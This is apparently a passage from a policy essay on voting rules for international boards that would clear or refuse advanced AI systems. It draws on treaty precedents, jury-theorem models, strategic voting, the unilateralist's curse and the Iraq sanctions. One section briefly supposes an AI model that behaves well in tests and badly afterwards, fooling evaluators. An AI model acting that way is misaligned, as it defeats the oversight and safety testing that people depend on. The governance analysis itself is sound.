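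Both treaties also bar the accusing and accused states from voting on the inspection. An AI treaty could bar a laboratory's home government from voting on that laboratory's training run, but excluding interested states from a vote on a general limit would be impractical, because every state with an AI industry would have an interest in the result.

All these votes concern the investigation of a possible breach. The test-ban negotiators also discussed something closer to clearance, because China wanted to keep the option of nuclear explosions for mining and other civilian work. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reports that Iran proposed permitting such an explosion if four fifths of the parties agreed that its benefits had been demonstrated. Several states were interested at first, partly because they expected nobody would ever meet the condition. Japan, Canada,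 Australia and Germany objected that the proposal would give the nuclear powers an excuse to keep their weapons designers and laboratories at work.

The final treaty has a much stricter rule. A review conference must first decide by consensus that civilian explosions may be permitted, and the parties must then agree by consensus on an amendment. The negotiators gave up majority voting altogether when they had to provide for lifting a ban. The comparison with AI is imperfect because most of them saw little value in civilian explosions, so they would have lost almost nothing if permission were wrongly refused. The rule is still a reason for caution about treating the 30 votes for an inspection as a precedent for clearing an AI system.

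### When the states with the laboratories lose the vote

The main objection to majority rule is that the states with the most advanced laboratories could lose the vote and leave. A majority that wanted cheap access to better AI could clear a system that the United States and China both considered dangerous, or a majority that feared American dominance could refuse a system that the United States was sure was safe.

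MIRI's draft tries to make leaving unattractive. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and spend that time removing or disabling its large clusters of AI chips under the agency's supervision. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could sabotage or bomb its facilities. Probably no one could impose these terms on a nuclear power. Miotti asks only for six months' notice and an explanation.

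Great powers have walked away from security agreements. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, in 2023. Neither country did so because it had lost a vote, and decisions under New START required both sides' consent. These cases are weaker evidence against majority voting than they first appear, because a great power may leave even when it has a veto.

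One reply to the objection is to reserve seats for the states with the most at stake. The IAEA's board keeps 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, according to Wasil and colleagues. The test-ban treaty requires each region to fill at least a third of its seats largely on the basis of nuclear capability, for a total of at least 20 of the 51. Reserved seats guarantee these states a hearing, but they can still be outvoted. The five permanent members of MIRI's council would lose if the other ten voted together. Those five are also an odd choice for AI, since Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which matter a great deal to the supply of advanced chips, would have to win election.

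Weighted votes go further by giving some states more votes than others. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes them for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would vote in proportion to their investment, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The paper justifies this as a concession needed to secure American participation and as a way to keep decisions quick.

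Forethought would require a double majority for major decisions, including whether to deploy a system. A proposal would need two thirds of the weighted votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founding members, the United States and eight allies. Members other than the United States could cast at most 48% of the votes, so nothing major could pass against American wishes. But the United States would also need the agreement of at least five of the other founders, and any four of them could stop it from deploying a system. A double majority can reassure a leading power without letting it approve its own systems alone, and no small state can block a decision by itself.

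This works in theory partly because the founders are American allies. China could join, but not as a founding member. A global board would need voting weights that both the United States and China would accept, and those are hard to find. If votes followed computing power and the United States had 50%, China 20% and everyone else 30%, a two-thirds requirement would let the United States block any clearance alone, while China would need allies. China would have little reason to accept that. To protect both countries equally, the formula would have to give each more than a third of the votes. Each would then have a veto, as on the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose.

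## The case for giving the leading AI powers a veto

Negotiators could simply write vetoes for the United States and China into the agreement if any voting formula acceptable to both would give each a veto anyway. Supporters of this position point out that no court or police force can hold a great power to a treaty, so an agreement lasts only while the states able to build the most advanced AI prefer staying to leaving. Neither country would let other governments rule on something that could decide its security.

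The United States and China matter most because they are ahead of everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Other countries therefore have to join eventually, but the agreement cannot start without these two. David Abecassis, a co-author of the plan, describes it as a defensive military coalition and compares it to alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat.

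Diplomacy has so far followed the same route, since the AI dialogue of 2026 is between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues outline a process that begins with a joint declaration and secure channels between the two governments and brings in other states later.

### The agreement of November 2025

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the two countries joint control through the Executive Council. The council sets policy and the budget, and appoints the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical secretariat. It can act only by consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, the council would consist of these two countries "initially and perhaps ultimately".

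| Decision | Who must agree | If one power objects |
|---|---|---|
| Change the training limit | The technical body, with no veto from either power | The limit stays |
| Keep an emergency change beyond 30 days | Both powers | The change lapses |
| Exempt a safe activity from the limit | The technical body, with no veto from either power | No exemption |
| Allow a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Inspectors from both powers | No run |
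| Order a challenge inspection | Both powers | No inspection |
| Amend an article | Both powers | The article stays |

The draft sets no deadline for vetoing a new training limit, so it is unclear whether a government that stays silent has accepted the change or can still block it months later.

Requiring approval for individual runs would affect fairly small projects. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week. A university in Seoul that wanted to train for longer would have to show the technical body its code and data, then get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Either inspector could refuse or demand changes, and the draft does not require them to give reasons.

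Both governments would at least be well informed when they used their vetoes. The technical body must share everything it learns with them, and each power also runs its own verification with its intelligence services, so neither has to trust the secretariat's summary or the other's word.

The same institute's treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* instead lets a 15-member council raise the training limit by a simple majority of those voting. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that authority should reflect who leads in AI, and that an agreement can adapt faster when fewer parties must approve changes. They also expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. They model the council on the IAEA's board, but the resemblance is loose because that board has 35 members.

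### What lifting the ban would take

Raising the training limit would not legalize superintelligence. Article I forbids superintelligence at any scale, and Article II defines it as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system with that ability would remain illegal even if every scientist were convinced that the system would never use it. Allowing such a system would require an amendment.

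1. The technical body tests models trained within the existing limits. The draft intends these tests for adjusting the limits, but they would also help the two governments judge whether methods of controlling AI work.
2. The United States and China agree to propose an amendment. Other parties can recommend one through the Director-General, and the council has to consider it but does not have to take it up.
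3. The council sends the text to all parties and explains its reasons and the expected effects.
4. Both council members adopt the amendment, and it takes effect for everyone. No other party votes on it or ratifies it, and the draft does not provide a period for comment.
5. A developer applies to start a training run. The training limit must also have risen far enough to allow it. Unless the amendment changes the approval procedure, inspectors from both countries still have to sign, and the technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities or behavior.

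Either government can block the amendment by refusing to propose or adopt it, or by telling its inspector not to sign. If both are willing, they face very few other obstacles. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, but the amendment procedure does not require the council to apply them. The council must hold review conferences every three years that are open to all parties, but these conferences cannot amend anything.

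The book's treaty is much stricter because every party must accept an amendment. If 150 states had joined, ending the ban would require the consent of all 150 under that treaty and of two under this one. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", which is hard to reconcile with an article that requires only two. They may have meant to include a wider vote.

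### Voting without an enforcer

Economic theory offers some support for vetoes. Standard voting models have trouble explaining why so many international bodies decide by unanimity. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) argue that this is because the models assume somebody can enforce the result, whereas a sovereign state can ignore a vote it has lost.

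Their working paper, Maggi and Morelli (2003), contains the full model. Members vote again and again on joint actions, each of which succeeds only if everyone takes part. A successful action gives every member a benefit *B*. Taking part costs a member either *L*, which is less than *B*, or *H*, which is more, and only the member itself knows which. Nobody knows in advance which side it will be on in future votes. With *N* members, the action is worthwhile for the group as a whole if the number of low-cost members is at least

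*N* × (*H* − *B*) / (*H* − *L*).

For example, suppose there are nine states, with *B* = 1, *L* = 0.5 and *H* = 1.8. Each supporter gains 0.5 from an action and each opponent loses 0.8. If six states support it, they gain 3.0 in total and the three opponents lose 2.4. If only five support it, the total gain is 2.5 and the total loss is 3.2. The best rule is therefore six votes out of nine, provided the three losers accept the result.

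A loser that refuses to take part saves 0.8 now but gives up the benefits of future cooperation. It will comply only if

*H* − *B* ≤ *U* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*).

Here *U* is the average gain a member expects from each future vote, and *δ* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to the next vote relative to the present one. If each state has an independent 80% chance of supporting any proposal, *U* is about 0.25, and the six-vote rule lasts only if *δ* is at least 0.76. Below that, the best rule that members will obey is unanimity, because it never requires a state to act against its own interest. Raising the requirement to eight votes would not help, because a single outvoted state would be just as tempted to defect.

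A majority rule lasts more easily when governments are stable, votes are frequent, members usually want the same things and the winners can compensate the losers. It is harder to sustain when the stakes are high. If a member stood to lose 80 instead of 0.8 in one exceptional vote, and future votes were still worth 0.25 each, *δ* would have to be about 0.997. Maggi and Morelli show that an organization may do best with unanimity on sensitive issues and a majority on technical ones, and point to the European Union's use of unanimity for foreign and security policy.

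Maggi and Morelli suggest in their closing remarks that giving only the more powerful members a veto could be best in some cases. These members have less to lose if the organization collapses, so the threat of collapse is less likely to make them comply. This is the closest thing to a theoretical case for the two-member council, but Maggi and Morelli offer it as an intuition and do not prove it.

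The model supports a veto over imposing restrictions much better than a veto over lifting them. In the model, states that fail to agree are free to do nothing, whereas under an AI ban they would have to keep observing the ban. Suppose the United States becomes convinced that it can build superintelligence safely and China disagrees. China's veto would keep the ban in place, and the United States would have to keep giving up something it badly wants, just like a state that has lost a majority vote. The equivalent of the model's unanimity rule would be a ban that lapsed unless both powers regularly renewed it, which supporters of a ban would hardly want.

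A veto over lifting the ban therefore needs a means of enforcement. Withdrawal carries the same terms as under the book's treaty, including 12 months' notice and the loss of large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let China and the United States shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licenses.

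Scher also argues that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because a misaligned system would kill its builders too. A government that believes this has nothing to gain from cheating, but a dispute over clearance is most likely when one government has stopped believing it. The veto gives both powers a good reason to join, since neither can face new restrictions, or see a rival's system cleared, without its consent. Once they disagree about whether the ban should end, the veto is a weaker reason to remain in the agreement.

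### The states outside the council

Everyone would share the risk of a wrongful clearance, but only two governments would have a vote. Other parties could attend the review conferences and join the council's discussions when invited. Their strongest protection is a clause that lets any party take action, including cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort, against a project to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The council could remove that protection by amending the agreement to permit such a project. A state that objected could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters.

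Supporters can reply that these states would be worse off without the agreement. American and Chinese companies would continue their race, and other countries would have no vote on that either. This is a good reason for Kenya to prefer the agreement to nothing, but it does not justify leaving Kenya out of the decision to end the ban, because the United States and China could each still block the clearance of any system if Kenya also had a vote.

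The two powers might also clear a joint project for their own advantage while keeping the ban for everyone else. This is less likely because they are rivals, and each would worry that the other would gain more. Neither would want to build something that might kill its own people, either. But shared ownership could ease the first worry, and the second depends on how much risk they will accept. If most of the profits and military power went to them, they might accept a 3% chance of disaster that a country with no share in the project would refuse.

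Scher worries that both countries might separately divert some of their chips and top scientists to secret projects. If they did, neither would have much reason to approve a challenge inspection, and a third state's request for one could fail even if its evidence was good. Whistleblowers might still come forward, and the Director-General may publish detailed test results if that seems necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. The two governments could recall a Director-General who did this, but one acting alone could not. This arrangement protects the rest of the world if only one government is cheating, but much less if both are.

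### The price of consent

A veto is valuable even to a government that has no objection to the proposal, because it can demand something in return for its consent. Maggi and Morelli describe a related problem in votes where the winners compensate the losers. Members who favor an action are tempted to vote against it to get the compensation. A veto makes this tactic more powerful because the others cannot act without the member who refuses.

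Suppose that clearing an American system would be worth $100 billion to the United States and $10 billion to China. China would benefit from agreeing at once, but with a veto it could hold out for lower tariffs or looser export controls. If the two governments split the total gain of $110 billion equally, China would get $55 billion, of which $45 billion would come from American concessions. On a board of nine states where six votes were enough, the United States could usually seek another state's vote instead, so no single state could demand nearly as much.

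A government could also approve a system it believed to be dangerous in return for a concession such as a trade deal, and the evidence would probably be unclear enough for it to defend the decision. Such bargains would be easy to arrange when the same officials handle AI and economic policy, as Treasury Secretary Bessent does for the United States. A treaty could require both governments to publish technical reasons for approving or refusing a clearance, alongside the technical body's assessment. That would make a bad bargain more embarrassing, but a determined government could find experts to defend either decision.

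Scher and colleagues allow for more states to join the council and expect candidates to have significant power or particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips. A larger council would make a self-serving deal between the United States and China harder, though most of the world would still have no vote. If every new member had a veto, each clearance would also be harder to obtain, and the applicant would keep less of the gains. With five veto holders splitting the gains equally, an applicant would keep a fifth of them instead of half.

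A better solution would be to keep the two vetoes and require wider consent only for lifting the ban, along the lines of Forethought's double majority. Both powers and two thirds of the other parties would have to agree to lift it. The United States and China could not end the ban by themselves, and no small state could demand much for its vote. The council could still tighten the restrictions quickly. Both powers would keep their protection against being overruled, but a government that already expected to build superintelligence one day might want something in return for giving up the power to end the ban with only the other's agreement.

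## How voting rules trade wrongful clearance against wrongful refusal

Requiring more votes before a board can clear a system usually makes wrongful clearance rarer and wrongful refusal more common. Analysts can use voting theory to estimate how often a rule produces each error, but not to decide which error is worse. Sometimes one rule produces more of both errors than another.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

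In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about groups that vote on a question with one right answer. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and the members judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100%. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists further assumptions, such as a choice between exactly two options, but competence and independence matter most here.

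Competence means each member does better than a coin toss, and independence means members do not share their errors. Members can still be independent if they agree because a system really is safe, but not if they agree because they read the same misleading report.

The theorem treats all mistakes alike, whereas a clearance board has to keep its two errors apart. If each of *n* independent members votes to clear with probability *v*, the chance that at least *k* of them do so is

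Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *v*<sup>*j*</sup> × (1 − *v*)<sup>*n* − *j*</sup>, summed over *j* from *k* to *n*.

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. Using the value of *v* for an unsafe system gives the chance of a wrongful clearance, *A*. Using the value for a safe system and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of a wrongful refusal, *R*. As before, let *p* be the probability that the system is unsafe, and let a wrongful clearance be *W* times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The expected cost of a rule is then

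*p* × *W* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *R*.

This example uses a board of 15 members, the size of the council in MIRI's book treaty. Each member votes to clear a safe system with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. These probabilities are invented because nobody has measured how well any board would judge advanced AI. The results are therefore useful for comparing voting rules, but not as forecasts.

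| Rule | Clears an unsafe system | Refuses a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (8 of 15) | 0.42% | 0.003% |
| Two thirds (10 of 15) | 0.011% | 0.22% |
| Three quarters (12 of 15) | 0.0001% | 5.6% |
| Unanimity (15 of 15) | Almost never | 79.4% |
| Two members, each with a veto | 4% | 19% |

Unanimity refuses so many safe systems because 15 people who are each right 90% of the time will all be right only about 21% of the time. The two veto holders do worse than the simple majority on both errors. If the board's members are independent, accuracy gives no reason to prefer the vetoes, whatever *W* is, and the case for them has to rest on getting the United States and China to join.

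The best number of votes to require depends only weakly on *W*, because each member who votes "yes" instead of "no" multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 36. Suppose that safe and unsafe systems are equally common. If the board votes eight to seven for clearance, the system is about 12 times as likely to be unsafe as safe, because a safe system would hardly ever get seven "no" votes. The odds that it is safe rise to 2.9 to 1 at nine votes to six and to 104 to 1 at ten to five.

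A board should clear a system when the odds that it is safe exceed *W*, so requiring ten votes is best for anyone whose *W* is between 2.9 and 104. The two judges in the earlier example, who set *W* at 20 and at 100, would disagree about a system with a 2% risk but could agree on the ten-vote rule. Requiring unanimity would be best only for someone who thought a wrongful clearance more than 175 million times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

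### If the members are less competent

These results assume that members usually recognize an unsafe system. A model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards could fool most of them. If each member voted to clear such a model with probability 0.6, a simple majority would clear it 79% of the time, compared with 60% for one member deciding alone. Adding members would make wrongful clearance even more likely, because a majority vote amplifies the way its members already lean.

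A higher requirement offers some protection against this. With the same easily fooled members, the board would clear the unsafe model 40% of the time if it needed ten votes and 9% of the time if it needed 12. Requiring 12 votes instead of ten would also raise the share of safe systems it refused from 0.22% to 5.6%, provided members still judged those as well as before. Doubt about the board's competence is therefore a better argument for a three-quarters majority than a high value of *W* is.

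A board can decide accurately with some poor judges if a majority of its members are excellent. *More, better or different?* (2024) discusses a theorem by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding about which mix of members does best for a given average competence. If three members are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. If two are always right and the third is right only 10% of the time, the average is still 70%, but the majority is always right. Spreading seats across the world's regions therefore need not reduce accuracy if enough governments send people who can interpret the evidence.

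### When members vote in blocs

Independence is the harder assumption to defend. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) says votes may be correlated because members influence one another in discussion, draw on the same information or vote strategically. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) calls the assumption "quite unrealistic" and notes that Condorcet's result fails without it. Mathematicians have proved versions of the theorem for dependent voters, but these hold only if the correlation between votes is weak enough.

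On a board of states, alliances are an obvious source of correlated votes (the IAEA's record shows how far real boards divide this way). Suppose the 15 members form three blocs of five, and each bloc votes as one. Each bloc judges as well as a single member did, but the board now has only three separate opinions. Under a simple majority, any two blocs can clear a system.

| Rule with three blocs | Clears an unsafe system | Refuses a safe system |
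|---|---|---|
| 8, 9 or 10 votes (two blocs) | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| 11 or more votes (three blocs) | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two members, each with a veto | 4% | 19% |

The majority now clears an unsafe system about 25 times as often as it did with independent members, and the comparison with the vetoes becomes a real choice. If safe and unsafe systems are equally common, the vetoes have the lower expected cost when

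0.04*W* + 0.19 < 0.104*W* + 0.028,

which means when *W* is greater than about 2.5. Most people who fear a takeover by AI would put *W* far above that. The answer also depends on how often unsafe systems come before the board. If only one in ten were unsafe, *W* would have to exceed about 23 before the vetoes were better.

Raising the vote threshold can also reduce wrongful clearances. When *W* is above 2.5 and the two kinds of system are equally common, requiring all three blocs to agree, which takes 11 votes, has a lower expected loss than either of the other rules. The usual two-thirds requirement of ten would change nothing, because two blocs of five can supply ten votes. If members voted independently, the eleventh vote would make little difference. Drafters who copy a fraction from other treaties could miss this, so they should check whether the likely alliances can reach the required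 number.

Members can also share errors without belonging to an alliance. Suppose that in one case out of ten, 15 otherwise independent members all rely on the same test result and vote the same way. A simple majority would then clear an unsafe system 2.4% of the time instead of 0.42%. Requiring more votes could not bring the figure below 2%, because when the members share a mistake, all 15 vote to clear the system.

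*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates correlated errors in a panel of 14 AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 will be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66. Someone who saw only the 14 matching answers would take them as near certainty. The figures come from synthetic data and do not measure how correlated real AI advisers are, but they are a warning to any board whose members all use similar AI tools to review a safety case.

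More separate evidence would help here, unlike more votes. Fifteen governments that read the same report from one technical secretariat might be little better than a single judge, however many of them had to agree. The smallpox campaign had laboratories in both Atlanta and Moscow test its specimens. An AI board could likewise give different teams access to the model and keep their findings apart until each had reached a conclusion.

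### When members vote strategically

We have assumed so far that each member votes according to what the evidence suggests to them. Under a unanimity rule, a member who cares only about the right outcome may have a reason to vote differently.

The research on this concerns criminal juries, but it also applies to clearance if convicting an innocent defendant is read as clearing an unsafe system, and acquitting a guilty one as refusing a safe system. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which amounts to a high value of *W*. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* explains that his maxim makes it natural to require more votes to convict, accepting some loss of accuracy in return for fewer wrongful convictions. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argue in *Convicting the Innocent* that this trade may not be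 available, because in their model unanimity can produce many errors of both kinds.

Suppose one member of the same board of 15 has evidence that suggests the system is unsafe, with *W* still at 20 and safe and unsafe systems equally common. Under unanimity, this member's vote changes the result only if the other 14 all vote to clear. If those 14 are voting on their own evidence, the system is almost certainly safe, and this member should vote to clear it too. But if every member with doubts reasons this way, a vote to clear no longer shows that a member found the system safe, so members no longer have this reason to ignore their own evidence.

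The model's equilibrium lies between these extremes, where members whose evidence suggests danger do equally well voting either way. In this example, they vote to clear 58% of the time. The board then clears an unsafe system 0.23% of the time and refuses a safe one 47% of the time. Requiring ten votes would cut these error rates to 0.011% and 0.22%, and would leave members no reason to vote against their own evidence.

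Making the board larger doesn't solve the problem. With 193 members, as many as the United Nations has, the board requiring unanimity would clear an unsafe system 0.30% of the time and refuse a safe one 51% of the time. As the board grows, doubters become more inclined to assume that so many colleagues cannot all be wrong.

Coughlan (1999), in *Public Institutions and Private Incentives*, reproduces a similar example from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's work, with 12 jurors who each read the evidence correctly 80% of the time. A wrongful conviction counts as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. When seven votes are needed to convict, the jury convicts an innocent defendant 0.4% of the time and acquits a guilty one 1.9% of the time. When the vote must be unanimous, these rates rise to just over 0.6% and about 65%. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* cites a later finding by Dekel and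 Piccione that the same predictions hold when jurors vote one after another, so a roll call would not remove the problem.

### Whether discussion changes the result

Coughlan defends unanimity by making the model more like a real trial. Almost all American jurisdictions require a unanimous vote to acquit as well as to convict, and a split jury usually leads to a new trial. A juror's vote can then matter either when all the others want to convict or when all the others want to acquit. For a juror who doubts the defendant's guilt, the second is more likely. Jurors therefore have a better reason to vote on their own evidence, and if they do, unanimity produces fewer wrongful convictions and fewer wrongful acquittals than any lower requirement.

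This defense works only within a range of values for *W*. In Coughlan's model, honest voting is stable if a single juror, deciding alone, would convict on incriminating evidence and acquit on exonerating evidence. If guilt and innocence are equally likely and jurors read the evidence correctly 80% of the time, *W* has to be between 1/4 and 4. Someone who sets *W* at 20 would refuse to convict on one piece of such evidence. For the condition to hold at that value, the evidence would have to be right at least 95% of the time, and today's tests of advanced AI are far less reliable than that.

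Coughlan argues that ordinary juries will usually meet the condition, partly because lawyers can dismiss candidates with extreme standards of proof. In an example based on California's jury-selection rules, with invented figures for the candidates' standards, the condition holds 99.9% of the time. Nobody would screen a board of states this way, and a government with a very high or very low *W* would appoint someone who shared it. The board would also need a rule that sent every split vote to a new panel, whereas most of the AI proposals leave the restriction in place after a split vote.

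Coughlan's other change is more useful for a treaty. The jurors take a non-binding straw vote, hear the totals and then take the vote that counts. If everyone on the board of 15 set *W* at 20 and reported their evidence honestly, they would all want to clear a system that at least ten of them had found safe. The formal voting rule would then hardly matter. Even a unanimity rule would give the same results as a ten-vote rule, because the doubters would openly accept the majority's evidence.

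Members are less likely to report honestly when they disagree about *W*. Suppose one member sets it at 5,000 and therefore wants 12 favorable findings. Under unanimity, this member can hold the whole board to that standard. If the others expect this, a member with an unfavorable finding has a reason to report a favorable one to help reach 12. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people thought.

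Publishing technical reasons would make a bad bargain between veto holders more embarrassing. It would also make false reporting harder if each member's test results came out before the vote.

### What happened in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory with experimental juries of three or six people. Some juries needed a majority to convict and others needed unanimity, and only some could deliberate before voting.

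The individual jurors behaved roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted to convict even when their own evidence pointed toward innocence. But contrary to the prediction, the juries as a whole convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, as supporters of unanimity had expected.

Guarnaschelli and colleagues explained both findings with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Small departures from perfect strategy matter a lot under unanimity, because a single vote against prevents a conviction. If doubters on the example 15-member board vote to clear 40% of the time instead of 58%, the chance of clearing an unsafe system falls from 0.23% to about 0.005%, while the chance of refusing a safe one rises from 47% to 60%.

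The experiment is some evidence that requiring unanimity would not backfire by increasing wrongful clearances. It does not reduce the concern about wrongful refusals, which remain very common in the example whether members vote honestly, strategically or somewhere in between. The result also may not apply to a treaty, because the laboratory groups were small and their members had no government instructions to follow and did not have years to learn how their colleagues vote.

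### When any one state may clear its own systems

The opposite extreme from unanimity is to let a single vote clear a system. This happens without an agreement, since each government can decide for itself whether its companies' systems are safe. It could also happen under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, if each country's institute ruled only on that country's models.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyze cases in which any one of several actors can take a step that affects them all. When each actor relies on its own judgement, the step happens more often than it should, even if every actor wants only the common good. This is the unilateralist's curse. The actor who goes ahead tends to be the one who has most overestimated the benefits or underestimated the harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's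 Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Suppose that several states each have a laboratory that wants to build the same kind of unsafe system, and each state can give clearance alone. If they judge independently, with the same 20% chance of error as before, the chance that at least one gives clearance is 1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* states. That is 36% for two states, 67% for five and 96% for 15. If the United States and China each held a veto over every clearance, the chance would be 4%, one-ninth of what it would be if each could act alone.

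Self-interest and fear that a rival will go first would make matters worse. But the curse would remain without either motive, so appointing more public-spirited regulators in each country would not remove it.

Common testing methods would reduce the danger when each state rules alone. If five states all use the same tests and make the same mistakes, at least one of them will clear the unsafe system 20% of the time instead of 67%, because there is only one chance of error instead of five. Shared errors have the opposite effect on a majority vote, so some variety in methods is an advantage when the states vote together on a board.

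States can also learn from each other's refusals. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the problem is smaller when actors take account of what others have done. In the running example, a favorable finding makes a system 4.5 times as likely to be safe as unsafe. If the state then learns that one other government tested a similar system and found it unsafe, the system becomes about 1.8 times as likely to be unsafe as safe. But the state has to know that the other government refused because of the evidence. It will ignore the refusal if it suspects that a rival is exaggerating the danger to slow the state down, and if the rival has no such system to test, there is no refusal to learn from.

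Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* lists the main remedies as a procedure for deciding as a group, discussion before anyone acts, and a norm of deferring to the others. It gives a single nation's use of geoengineering as another example of the problem. A board with the power to clear AI systems would be a formal version of the group procedure. Discussion needs no treaty, and an exchange of test results between the United States and China would be a start.

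*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history does not support the case for conformity, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. When an action needs everyone's permission, the most timid or most self-interested person in the group can block it, and many useful things would never have happened under such a rule. This is a fair argument against requiring unanimity for risks of ordinary size. It is weaker for superintelligence, because people survived past mistakes and could correct them, but they might not survive a wrongful clearance. The argument also does little to support letting each state decide alone when a majority vote is available. Even the three-bloc majority, the least careful board considered here, would clear an unsafe system only 10.4% of the time, compared with 36% when either of two states can go ahead alone.

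## What happens when the judges cannot agree

If all nine members of a board vote and a simple majority decides, either the members who want to lift a ban or those who want to keep it will have the five votes they need, so it makes no difference which side has to propose the motion. If the treaty requires a two-thirds majority and four or five members want to lift the ban, neither side has the necessary six votes. The ban then stays if the treaty requires six votes to lift it, and ends if the treaty requires six votes to renew it. When two powers each hold a veto, this default rule decides the outcome every time they disagree.

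When a voting rule is hard to satisfy, the side that has to assemble the votes is at a large disadvantage. The United Nations Security Council has placed that burden on opposite sides in different cases. A resolution needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. This rule kept a restriction on Iraq in place for twelve years. In Iran's case, it first ended one restriction and later brought others back.

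### Iraq: sanctions until the Council agreed to end them

The UN Security Council banned trade with Iraq after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms for ending the ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil. It passed on 3 April 1991 by 12 votes to 1, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers and any material for nuclear weapons. It also had to accept inspections and long-term monitoring.

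Under paragraph 22 of the resolution, the export ban would end once the Council had approved a compensation program for victims of the invasion and there was "Council agreement" that Iraq had completed the disarmament steps. The cease-fire in the same resolution required no such agreement and took effect when Iraq officially accepted the terms, which the Council's president confirmed in an April 1991 letter.

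The timetable suggests that the Council expected to finish quickly. Iraq had 15 days to declare its weapons, and officials had 45 days to draw up a plan for their inspection and surrender, which was to be carried out within another 45 days. The Council also promised to review the ban regularly, starting within 120 days. But a review did not have to end in a decision, and the ban continued if the members disagreed.

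Under the resolution, the ban on Iraqi exports would remain until the Security Council voted to lift it, which gave each permanent member a reverse veto. The United States could keep the ban in place even if the other 14 members believed that Iraq had disarmed. If the resolution had instead let the ban expire after a year, Russia or China could have ended it by vetoing an extension.

Inspectors from a UN special commission and the IAEA found and destroyed much of the Iraqi arsenal, including tens of thousands of chemical munitions. They also had good reasons to distrust Iraq. It hid its biological weapons program until 1995, and because it had destroyed many other weapons in secret, it could not prove what had become of them. By late 1997 the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still produce significant amounts of material for nuclear weapons, but the special commission still could not account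 for all the chemical and biological weapons. Paragraph 22 required every disarmament step to be complete, so progress on nuclear weapons alone could not end the ban.

In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. Iraq had its own reasons for concealment, but her statement gave it less reason to cooperate, because the United States, which held a veto, had now said that disarmament would not be enough to end sanctions.

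Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. A year later the UN Security Council offered to suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with a new inspection body. Each suspension would lapse unless the Council renewed it, so any permanent member could have brought the sanctions back by vetoing renewal. Iraq did not accept the offer, and inspectors did not return until November 2002.

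In March 2003, the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program, and Hans Blix, who led the other inspectors, said he needed months to settle the remaining questions. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. The Council ended most of the trade sanctions in May, after the government they were meant to disarm had fallen. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* lists 39 resolutions on the dispute from the end of 1991 to 2002, and none of them contains the agreement that paragraph 22 required.

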